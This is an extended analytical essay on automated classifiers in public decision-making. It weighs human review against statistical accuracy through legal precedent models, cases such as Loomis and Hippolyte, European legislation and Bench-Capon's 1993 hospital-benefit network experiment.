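If missed features affect one case in ten, a reviewer can be fairly careless and still do more good than harm. An agency that does not know how common missed features are therefore cannot tell whether a given override rate is too high. Careless overrides do more harm when the classifier is more accurate on ordinary cases, because each one is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

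The last row applies only if the errors the reviewer corrects are more serious than those the reviewer introduces. This is plausible in child protection, where a missed fact might leave a child in danger and a mistaken override might lead to an unnecessary visit. It is less plausible for the hospital benefit, since losing the money hurts an ordinary claimant about as much as a claimant with an unusual story.

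It is also pessimistic to assume that overrides are random. A reviewer who is right in 40% of the overrides on ordinary cases, instead of 20%, loses only 2 right answers per 10 overrides, and the break-even rate rises to about 4%. An agency could improve the odds further by asking reviewers for a documented fact that is not among the inputs, such as the closed road, rather than a feeling that the claimant is unreliable.

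### What the statistical advantage depends on

The formula's success follows largely from the way researchers keep score, according to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Suppose that N people each have an outcome y, either 1 or 0, and that nₓ of them share the case description x. Everyone with that description gets the same prediction, d. Let qₓ be the share of them whose outcome is 1, and let S(d, y) be the score for predicting d when the outcome is y. The average score is then:

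Σₓ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(d, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(d, 0)]

For each description, the best prediction depends only on qₓ and the scoring method. If the score counts correct answers, the best prediction is the more common outcome, as it was for the 100 identical claims. Past cases give a good estimate of qₓ, so a formula that counts them is hard to improve on. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

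The proof applies only when the person and the formula have the same data, so it does not cover an official who has heard about the flood. For such cases, Meehl, whom Recht quotes, proposed checking how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different. But Katsikopoulos and colleagues note that clinicians rarely get feedback on their judgments, and an official who never hears what happened afterward can't learn which exceptions were sound.

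Recht's further conditions are that there are only a few possible answers, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. Meehl considered human expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Even on suitable problems, a formula may have too few useful factors, and it can go out of date within a few years if nobody maintains it. Grove and Meehl reply that change also misleads people, whose experience comes from the past too. They agree, however, that a major legal or social change calls for new studies and an updated formula.

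Most of the research concerns predictions that can be checked against later events, such as grades or new offenses. No later event shows whether the pensioner was entitled to the hospital benefit, because that depends on what the conditions mean. The evidence therefore applies more directly to bail, where a tool predicts missed court dates, than to eligibility for benefits.

### Average accuracy and the individual

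Some critics reject average accuracy as the measure. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not therefore have an 80% chance of reoffending. That person will either reoffend or not, for reasons found in their own life rather than in the population.

Grove and Meehl answer that frequencies are a sensible guide to a single case when nothing better is available. They give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. Everyone would agree that the choice matters, even though the prisoner will play only once.

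Unlike the prisoner, who can't look inside the chambers, an official can find out whether a road is open. Once the official knows, the 96% success rate for similar claims is no longer a good reason to pay this one. Grove and Meehl's reply justifies relying on frequencies under uncertainty, but not leaving a decisive fact unchecked.

Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. A magistrate might release a defendant whose children have nobody else to look after them, although she is likely to miss court. If she does, a researcher who scores only attendance will count the release as a mistake, even if the magistrate foresaw the risk and thought it worth taking.

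If an agency owes each claimant a decision on the facts of the case, it cannot excuse the pensioner's wrong result by pointing to 96 correct ones. But it owes the same to ordinary claimants, whose correct results a reviewer might override by mistake. An agency that allows exceptions for cases like the pensioner's therefore also owes ordinary claimants some check on the reviewer.

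## The view that the list of factors can be kept open

Courts often meet facts that no earlier court considered. A judge who does not want to follow an earlier decision can then point to a relevant difference between the two cases, which lawyers call distinguishing the precedent. Researchers in AI and law, who build computer models of legal argument, have described this practice precisely enough for a program to check it. Their work suggests a hopeful answer to the problem of the closed road, which is to treat a classifier's factors as a current list that its builders can extend, as courts do.

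### Arguing from old cases

In this field, a factor is a typical pattern of facts that favors either the plaintiff, who brings the case, or the defendant. Two early programs, Kevin Ashley's HYPO and Vincent Aleven's CATO, used factors to generate arguments about trade secret cases, in which a company claims that someone misused its confidential information. CATO, which Aleven designed to teach law students, has 26 factors, 13 for each side.

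*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes how CATO builds an argument in three steps. In one example, the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee to get a secret. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had also told outsiders the secret, and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. The plaintiff first cites an earlier case won by a company that had also taken security measures and told outsiders its secret. The defendant then distinguishes that case by pointing out that it involved deception and did not involve a product that competitors could reverse-engineer. Finally, the plaintiff replies that bribery can take the place of deception, since both are improper ways to get a secret.

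CATO can distinguish cases only by its 26 factors. But a new fact can sometimes fall under an existing factor, because someone has to decide which factors apply. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) gives the example of security measures, which favor the plaintiff if they were adequate and the defendant if they were not. A judge could therefore treat a new kind of security lapse as inadequate measures without adding a factor. According to the paper, researchers have paid less attention to the step of deciding which factors apply than to the others.

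### How a precedent ranks reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed this style of argument into a theory of when an earlier decision binds a later court, known as the reason model. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, define a precedent in this model as three things, written here as:

(x, R, o)

The case description x is the set of factors present that favor either side. The outcome o is the side that won. The reason R contains the winner's factors that the court considered sufficient for the decision. In deciding the case, the court ranked R above all the loser's factors in x. More exactly, a reason Y for the winner outranks a reason Z for the loser if Y includes all of R and Z contains only factors that the loser had in x.

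A set of precedents is consistent if it never ranks the same two reasons in opposite orders. A later court follows precedent if the set remains consistent after the court's decision is added.

A court's stated reason can omit some of the factors that favored the winner. Bench-Capon discusses a 1987 Alabama case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had a unique product and had taken security measures, but others could easily duplicate the recipe. The plaintiff won, and the passage Bench-Capon quotes does not rely on the product's uniqueness. Under the reason model, security measures alone therefore outrank ease of duplication. An older version, the result model, counts all the winner's factors as the reason, so a later court could distinguish the case because the new product was not unique.

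### A reason no court has weighed

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) apply Horty's model to the rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has banned a moped because it can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians (p₁), although people ride it for recreation (d₁). If the park authority is the plaintiff, the precedent is ({p₁, d₁}, {p₁}, plaintiff), which ranks {p₁} above {d₁}. A later court must also ban a motorized scooter with the same two features.

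To extend the example, imagine a volunteer first-aider who rides a moped in the park for fun and also uses it to reach people who collapse there. Emergency use (d₂) favors the rider, and no court has weighed it before. The court could give any of four rulings:

| Winner | Stated reason | New ranking | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park authority | Speed | {p₁} > {d₁, d₂} | Yes |
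| Rider | Recreation and emergency use together | {d₁, d₂} > {p₁} | Yes |
| Rider | Emergency use alone | {d₂} > {p₁} | Yes |
| Rider | Recreation alone | {d₁} > {p₁} | No |

A later court can rule for the rider without implying that the first court made a mistake, because the first court never compared speed with emergency use. Rigoni (2015), in *An improved factor based approach to precedential constraint*, calls it more cautious to rely on both of the rider's factors than on the new one alone. If a paramedic who never rides for fun later arrived on a fast motorcycle, a ruling based on emergency use alone would oblige the court to let the paramedic in, while the cautious ruling would leave the question open.

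A classifier trained before anyone raised emergency use has inputs only for p₁ and d₁. The first-aider's moped and the scooter have the same values for these inputs, so it classifies both as banned.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty shows that two models of precedent are equivalent. In the first, courts modify earlier rules, here by adding "unless the vehicle also serves emergencies". In the second, they gradually build a shared ranking of reasons. The first model is close to Hart's idea of a rule that ends in "unless".

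But if courts can always find a new factor, precedents might not bind anyone. Rigoni mentions the objection that every case contains some novel set of reasons for each side. The reason model alone cannot resolve this, because it takes the factors as given. It would allow a court to treat the moped's color as d₂. Judges would reject that argument because they share a sense of what is relevant, which the model does not represent.

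Heydari and Leowald expect the undecided area to shrink as precedents accumulate. This is true for a fixed list of factors, but a new factor enlarges the area again. Each additional yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible combinations, from four to eight in the park example. Adding emergency use, a reason in the rider's favor, changes nothing where precedent already required the rider to win, but it reopens any case that the park authority was bound to win.

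### Precedents as classifiers

Liu and colleagues prove that consistent precedents correspond to a certain kind of classifier. It is a function f that takes the set of factors present and returns 1 if the plaintiff must win, 0 if the defendant must win, and "?" if precedent allows either outcome. It has to meet two conditions:

1. It has a value for every combination of the listed factors. CATO's 26 factors have about 67 million combinations.
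2. If it returns 1 for one case, it also returns 1 for any case that has at least the same plaintiff factors and no additional defendant factors. The same applies to 0 with the sides reversed.

According to the theorem, a set of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier of this kind agrees with all of them, even when the winner has only the factors in the stated reason. To prove one direction, Liu and colleagues construct such a classifier, f. For each new case, f looks for a precedent whose reason is present and whose losing side had every factor that side has in the new case. It returns that precedent's outcome if there is one and "?" otherwise. For the other direction, suppose two precedents rank the same pair of reasons in opposite ways. Then f would have to return both 1 and 0 for a case containing just those reasons, which no function can do.

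The theorem gives the conditions a classifier must meet to respect precedent, but training does not guarantee that it will meet them. An ordinary classifier may violate the second condition, and many cannot output "?".

The "?" helps with an unforeseen feature only if somebody has listed the feature. If the builders of the park classifier had included emergency use as a factor, f would return "?" for the first-aider's moped, even if no past case involved an emergency. Without that input, f receives {p₁, d₁} and returns 1. Liu and colleagues assume a finite set of factors and define the function on it, so adding a factor means replacing f with a new function. Their proof gives a good reason to list possible factors early, but it doesn't provide a method for thinking of them.

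### Courts, dates and rules

Horty's model also assumes that past decisions do not contradict one another, although real ones sometimes do. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example with three trade secret cases:

- In Case 1, the plaintiff had taken security measures but had told outsiders the secret, and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. The plaintiff won.
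- In Case 2, the plaintiff had a stronger claim, with no disclosure to outsiders and a defendant who had used deception. The defendant won anyway.
- Case 3 has all the factors from both cases, and nobody has decided it yet.

Case 1 requires a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, and Case 2 requires a win for the defendant. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding the date of each decision, the court that made it, and which courts bind which others. If Case 2 came after Case 1 and from a higher court, it overruled Case 1, and Case 3 should go to the defendant. An earlier paper, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), also covers courts that decide a case without knowing of a binding precedent. If that happened in Case 2, the decision does not bind later courts, and Case 3 should go to the plaintiff. Both results assume that the remaining precedent comes from a court that binds the one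 hearing Case 3.

With these additions, a classifier can give different answers on the same facts before and after a new ruling. The additions also help explain why a new factor may spread slowly. In the paper's model of the English courts, a County Court's decisions bind nobody, so the first judge to accept a new factor may have no effect on the next case.

*Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) adds the court's reasoning to each decided case, in the form of rules that lead from the facts to intermediate conclusions, such as that the plaintiff had kept the information secret, and from there to the outcome. A new case has only its facts. Precedent may therefore bind it on the condition that the court first reaches certain intermediate conclusions.

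None of these additions identifies a relevant fact that nobody has listed. The 2025 model allows infinitely many possible facts, but a mathematician can define a function over facts without saying what they are, while an agency has to choose which facts to include on its form.

### Finding factors in written decisions

People usually extend such lists by reading cases. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a website that has helped thousands of people explore their rights in landlord and tenant disputes in Quebec. Its questions come partly from legislation and partly from how judges decide cases. In bedbug cases, for example, judges ask whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, although neither question appears in the legislation. The site leaves open-textured questions to the user and shows past rulings as a guide. A user who wonders whether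 a tenant is "frequently" late with the rent can read that seven late payments in 12 months counted as frequent, but two in three months did not.

Reading hundreds of cases takes a lot of time. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, tested whether language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write it, could draw up a list themselves. They used 174 American court opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion that a driver was trafficking drugs. The procedure had four stages:

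1. A language model located the part of each opinion that contained the court's analysis and conclusion. In a check on 103 opinions, the passages it chose contained on average 97% of the factors that an attorney had identified.
2. Language models read these passages from 50 opinions, ten at a time, and proposed factors. They had a definition of a legal factor and an example from trade secret law, but no list for drug cases.
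3. A person new to this area of law merged and reworded the proposals. In a separate run, language models did this too.
4. Language models marked which of the resulting factors appeared in each opinion, and two statistical methods used the factors to predict the court's conclusion.

The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual conclusions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The ranges cover results from the two statistical methods and, where language models marked the opinions, from two models.

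| Source of the list | Who marked the opinions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Experts | Language models | 0.32 to 0.61 |
| Language model proposals, refined by a person | Language models | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Language model proposals, refined by language models | Language models | About 0 to 0.36 |

The researchers held back a fifth of the opinions, about 35, for testing, so small differences between the scores mean little. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

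Every new list, including the one refined by a person, contained false factors, because a phrase can be common in opinions without being a reason for the decision. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts often mention but which affects how much a judge believes the officer, not how suspicious the driver was. Another was a police dog's alert, but officers use the dog only after they have formed a suspicion.

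One list also included disguise, such as Christmas wrapping paper. Gray and colleagues traced this to a Pennsylvania case in which a state trooper said that smugglers often wrap drugs in Christmas paper around the holidays. They had not noticed the passage before. Their expert list already had a factor for suspicious luggage, so disguise might be a new factor or only a form of that one. They think this depends on whether other judges have relied on disguise.

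Some later research on language models and precedent uses a closed list of factors. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which evaluates language models on legal reasoning, starts by defining the set of all possible factors and the side each one favors.

### What a revision costs

Gray and colleagues compare the language model to a lawyer reading a published case. The judge has already noticed the new fact and explained why it matters. The method can therefore shorten the time between a ruling and a revised list, but someone still has to make the ruling. If an agency lets a classifier decide every claim, there are no written reasons for a language model to read.

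Appeals may also reveal only some of the errors. If "distance" means distance travelled, the pensioner affected by the flood, whose husband is an in-patient, gets money she is not entitled to and has no reason to complain. An out-patient's wife in the same village is refused, although the longer journey now qualifies her. She might appeal if she realizes that the road matters. Westermann and Benyekhlef cite Canadian research finding that many people with legal problems did nothing about them, often because they believed nothing could be done, and that only a small minority went to court.

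Once somebody has noticed the factor, a court needs only one case to rank it, but a statistical classifier needs more. Suppose the agency adds a "road closed" box and enters 0 for every old claim. In a formula that multiplies each factor by a weight, the new weight is multiplied by zero in every training row, so any value for that weight fits the past decisions equally well.

New cases provide information slowly. Suppose that closed roads affect one out-patient claim in 1,000, and that in 80% of the affected claims the detour changes the correct decision from refusal to payment. A classifier that copies the majority of its past examples would learn the wrong answer 20% of the time from one example, about 6% of the time from five, and about 1% of the time from eleven. It would need roughly 11,000 out-patient claims to collect eleven examples. In-patient claims would need their own examples,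 because a longer journey counts against those claimants.

Because the ruling is clear, the agency could avoid this wait by asking how long the actual journey is and applying the 50-mile limit to the answer. This is harder in bail decisions, where the reason for a missed court date is one of several considerations and somebody has to decide how much it counts.

Even a quick repair comes too late for some people. If the agency handles 10,000 out-patient claims a year and takes 18 months to hear the first appeal and change the form, closed roads will affect about 15 claims in that time, and the agency will wrongly refuse about 12 of them. The claimant who appealed may get her money. To find the other 11, whose files do not mention the road, the agency would have to compare old addresses with flood reports or write to everyone it had refused because of distance.

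## The view that outputs should be proposals for a human to review

Supporters of human review want officials to treat every output as a proposal that takes effect only after a person with the power to reject it has considered the case. That person could take the closed road into account the day a claimant mentions it, even if the agency has not yet changed the form.

### Each case on its merits

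Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the value behind this view individual justice. It means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalizing from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this value. By this definition, a learned classifier cannot provide individual justice, no matter how accurate it is, because it generalizes from previous cases.

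Binns separates individual justice from consistency and from fairness between groups. Individual justice is also different from accuracy. A classifier that pays all 100 of the claims that look identical on paper treats them consistently and is right about 96, but nobody has assessed even those 96 on their merits. An official who listens to a claimant's account of the flood but misunderstands the law has assessed her claim individually and still got it wrong. The studies in which formulas beat clinicians measured accuracy, so they can't show how much accuracy an agency should give up for individual justice.

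Binns's definition is demanding, since officials generalize too. Someone who has handled hundreds of claims will judge a 90-mile journey partly by what other pensioners managed. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and governments, offers a weaker definition, under which an individualized decision may use information about other people as long as it does not ignore relevant information about the person concerned. A doctor who puts an old but healthy patient on a ventilator relies on both survival statistics and the patient's actual health. The weaker definition is easier to defend, and it identifies the fault in the pensioner's case more exactly, because it allows the classifier to use other people's claims but not to leave out her road.

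Human reasoning can in principle respond to any relevant fact, but the chapter accepts that people often waste this advantage. In Sarbin's study of college counselors, the high school record and the aptitude score accounted for 31% of the variation in students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counselors' predictions. Despite their extra information, the counselors gave too much weight to the two numbers that the formula also used.

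Binns raises the further difficulty that people may apply human judgment unevenly. If one official spends half an hour on a claim and another spends ten seconds on the next, review creates an inequality that the classifier alone would not.

### A duty to listen

English judges dealt with rigid policies long before public bodies had computers. Under the non-fettering principle, an official with discretion may follow a policy but must stay open to exceptions.

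In an early case from 1919, a company called Kynoch wanted to build a deep-water wharf on its land beside the Thames. The Port of London Authority refused permission because Parliament had given the Authority itself the job of providing such facilities. The court upheld the refusal because the Authority had fully considered Kynoch's case first. One of the judges, Lord Justice Bankes, explained that a public body with a policy acts lawfully if it hears the applicant and refuses unless there is something exceptional in the case, but unlawfully if it has decided to refuse to hear any application of a certain kind, whoever makes it.

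The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, returned to the question in a dispute over industrial grants. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The government had discretion to pay grants for new equipment, but had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. The rule was based on the price of a single cylinder, regardless of how many the company bought.

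Reid (1970), in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*, said that a large ministry handling many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He saw nothing wrong with that as long as officials were always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say", though they need not hold an oral hearing. The officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so the government could keep its £25 limit.

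By this reasoning, an agency that gives out discretionary grants could adopt a classifier's formula as its policy, however rigid the formula. It would break the law only if nobody there were willing to hear why a particular case is different. In Schauer's terms, a public body with discretion may give a generalization weight of its own but may not entrench it completely.

The Court of Appeal restated the principle in November 2025, in a case about the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children to document or obtain the right to live in Britain. Jeanell Hippolyte came to Britain from St Lucia at 17, left after her studies, and later returned. The Home Office refused her permission to stay permanently because she had not lived in Britain continuously since first arriving. She argued that the residence condition was a stand-in for strong ties to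 Britain, and that she had such ties. Seven of her siblings and half-siblings were British citizens living there.

In *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh, 2025), Hippolyte's lawyers had asked the Home Office to use its discretion, and it replied that discretion was not appropriate "as mandatory requirements have not been met". Singh called this a failure to exercise discretion. If officials consider exceptions only for people who meet the conditions, nobody who needs an exception can get one. Singh wrote that the minister must be willing to consider whatever an applicant wishes to say.

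The judgment applies the same reasoning to forms. The Home Office had argued that Hippolyte used the wrong one. Singh imagined an authority that accepts only online applications and ignores a letter from someone without a computer, and held that a policy on how to apply must be flexible too. So if an official has discretion, a claimant's letter about a flood counts even though the claim form's twelve boxes leave no space for it. *Discretion restated* (2026), by the law firm Capsticks, similarly warns public bodies that automate decisions against a "computer says no" approach.

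The duty is to consider an exception, so the applicant may still lose. Singh noted that Hippolyte could not necessarily expect to succeed. Kynoch and British Oxygen were both heard and refused.

The principle also applies only where an official has discretion. The hospital benefit has six fixed conditions, so an official can't waive the 50-mile limit for a claimant who seems deserving. The pensioner's argument is about what "distance" means, a question of law that she could raise on appeal.

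Even where the principle applies, it mainly helps people who speak up. It requires officials to listen, but Reid did not suggest that they must look for unusual facts. Claimants who would not appeal, because they don't realize that the road matters or because they gain from the mistake, will not mention the road to an official either.

### From written policies to software

Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, applies these rules to software. If a public body built a tool itself and its staff follow the outputs unthinkingly, the body could be unlawfully fettering its discretion. If an outside company built or runs the tool, the body could instead be unlawfully handing its decision to someone Parliament did not choose.

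Oswald's main example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the police in Durham, in northern England, used to forecast serious offending. It helped custody officers choose offenders for a program that helped with problems such as addiction and kept them out of court. HART had more than 4.2 million decision points, but it used only the Durham force's own records, not those of neighboring forces or the Police National Computer. An officer might know about those other records, or about the offender's job, mental health or family, or the victim's situation. Oswald argues that officers must be allowed and expected to take all relevant factors into account, and to record how they do so.

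This view is compatible with much of the psychologists' case. Grove and Meehl pointed out that if a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and a committee with the same facts predicts the opposite, the school has to follow one or the other. Oswald agrees, and accepts that the formula may often be the better choice. But somebody first has to check that the formula has all the facts and that its prediction answers the question the school must decide. For example, the school might have a policy of admitting students from deprived backgrounds even when they are likely to struggle. It may then have been right to admit such a student even if the formula correctly predicted that the student would do badly.

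Oswald also doubts that builders can avoid the need for review by adding factors. Family relationships and health conditions lose detail when they are turned into data, and someone will always have a relevant factor that the algorithm wasn't trained on.

Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, repeated this last point in a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, said that officials must not refuse to consider such factors, and that it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary decision without oversight by the person who holds the power. Citing Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, Sales added that courts may find automated systems unsuitable where officials are likely to need exceptions. A lecture does not bind any court, but this one sets out a practical test. The use of a system could be lawful if the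 human decision-maker:

- exercised meaningful oversight, beyond a token gesture
- had the authority and competence to change the decision
- considered all the relevant data.

An official who has only the twelve values and the output would fail the third condition whenever something else matters.

Sales suggests that agencies might use software for triage, to flag cases for a person to examine. This saves a lot of time, but it does not help with unrecorded features. The flooded pensioner's claim looks ordinary on paper, so the software would not flag it. A triage system therefore needs some other way for unusual cases to reach a person, such as letting any claimant ask for human review.

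In the lecture, Sales also recognises the value of consistency. Courts increasingly accept that applicants benefit when officials apply a policy the same way to everyone, and people sometimes have a right to a decision under a published policy. Software can help officials apply policies consistently. But Sales thinks that people must remain as "safety-valves" for unusual cases, particularly in welfare and social housing, and that being listened to by another human being also has value. This value does not depend on whether the official decides more accurately than the program, so the psychologists' comparisons do not measure it.

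### A score that judges may consider

American judges have considered how far a person may rely on a score when the law requires an individual decision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

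The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rates three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. Each score compares the defendant with people who have similar histories. The company kept its formula secret, although Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report. All three of his scores were high. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history under supervision. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison.

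Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualized sentence. The court agreed that a score based on group data can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense. If such a score had determined the sentence, it would have raised a constitutional problem. But the court thought that a judge who considers the score along with other evidence has more information and can therefore better fit the sentence to the person.

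The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report with a COMPAS score must include five written warnings:

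- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
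- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

None of these warnings lists facts that the score leaves out. The court addressed missing facts separately, quoting guidance from the state's corrections department. The department predicted that staff would disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances to which the tool "is not sensitive", and said staff should be encouraged to override it. The court expected judges to use similar discretion. The judgment gives no count of actual overrides.

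In the earlier made-up example of 1,000 cases, random overrides at that rate would lose about 59 right answers, far more than the 8 the reviewer gained. Encouraging overrides therefore makes sense only if staff can usually recognize the circumstances the department had in mind.

One concurring opinion stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction was easy to apply in Loomis, because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. It is harder to apply in a close case, where the other factors are evenly balanced and a high score persuades the judge to choose prison. The score then determines the outcome, even though the judge also considered many other factors.

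The sentencing judge also said that the scores reinforced the other factors. But COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already counted, so their agreement with those factors was weaker support than it seemed.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* criticizes the ruling for a different reason. It argues that a judge who does not know why a tool made its prediction can't tell how much weight to give it, and that supervision can't make up for a tool that is unfit for its purpose. A second concurring opinion in the case gives this some support, since it records that the court repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The chapter concludes that agencies should use a tool only if they can show that it takes the right considerations into account in the right way. That is a good reason to test tools before anyone uses them, but testing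 can't replace review, because a tool that passes every test will still lack inputs for features that nobody foresaw, such as a closed road.

### What legislation requires

European legislation gives some people a right to human review. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by legislation. A public authority will usually have to rely on the legislation exception, because people are rarely free to refuse consent to an authority. The legislation must include suitable safeguards.

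When the decision is based on a contract or consent, people can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not expressly require the reviewer to consider facts outside the system, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including any additional information the person provides. That would include the closed road.

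Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to banks, which made the lending decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The ruling suggests that an employee's approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22 when the score in practice determines the outcome, but it does not add to what a reviewer must consider.

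Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, and disregard, override or reverse that output. An official could therefore reject an output because of a fact the system lacks, but Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to look for such facts or to hear the claimant. Under the Act as passed, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026 in areas such as benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest.

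The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The Act permits many more such decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. For significant automated decisions, organizations must give people information and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't expressly require the reviewer to consider facts outside the system either, but a right to make representations would achieve little if the reviewer could look only at the twelve recorded values.

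The GDPR and the British law leave a similar gap. Their special rights apply to automated decisions, so a claimant may lose them if an official was meaningfully involved from the start. She then depends on how well that official did the job, and on whatever ordinary appeal the benefit allows.

### An award that a person must approve

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private alternatives to lawsuits, built human review into the AI arbitrator it introduced in November 2025. The system handles construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. It summarizes the claims in both sides' submissions, and the parties can check the summary for accuracy. It then analyzes the dispute and drafts an award, the arbitrator's binding decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final version.

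The arbitrator can read the same documents as the software, and so may notice a fact that the draft ignored. An official who receives only a score and twelve values could not do this. But because the arbitration has no hearing, the software and the arbitrator will probably both miss a fact that neither side wrote down.

The parties' check of the summary is a useful addition, since they know the dispute better than any reviewer and can object before anyone has a draft to defend. A benefits agency could cheaply do the same by sending the pensioner the twelve values on record and asking whether anything else affects her visits to the hospital. She might well mention the flood. Her answer would help only if the official read it before approving the payment, and people who are shown a confident output do not always look further.

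## Whether classifiers learn the factors they are given

An official who sees a box for age on the claim form will probably assume that the classifier takes age into account. This assumption can be wrong, since Bench-Capon's first networks largely ignored age. A careful official who makes it might ask about closed roads but not think to check whether the claimant is old enough for a pensioners' benefit.

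### The 1993 experiment

Bench-Capon invented the hospital benefit for this experiment. Nobody can be certain which conditions produced a set of real decisions, or therefore whether a network has found them. When the conditions are invented, a researcher can compare the network's behavior with the rule behind its training data. The comparison is about the rationale for a decision, meaning the conditions that justify it, rather than the decision itself.

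Each of the 2,400 training cases had 64 inputs. Twelve were the real factors, and Bench-Capon added the other 52 as irrelevant "noise" to see whether it would do any harm. Half of the claimants were eligible, and the other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, one for each condition. A program made everyone in a group fail that group's condition and filled in the other values at random, so many claimants failed several conditions at once.

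Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of nodes between the inputs and the output), and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. They classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the cases correctly.

He then created claimants who met the other five conditions and varied only their sex and age, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so even a small child would have qualified. The third network responded to age and sex, but it approved people who were far too young, and its thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of 5. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three. In a similar check on distance, the output of all three networks stayed near 1.

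### How a network can skip two conditions

Ignoring two conditions cost the networks very little, because a claimant who failed one condition usually failed another as well. To show this, Bench-Capon assumed that a claimant has an even chance of meeting any condition that the program left to chance. Suppose that a network has learned k of the six conditions and treats the rest as satisfied. It catches the 200k claimants who fail those conditions by design. It also catches most of the others, who happen to fail at least one of the k conditions by chance. The number it misses is:

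200(6 − k) / 2ᵏ

| Conditions learned | Ineligible claimants caught, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 700 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,125 |
| 4 | 1,175 |

A network that knows four conditions therefore makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99%.

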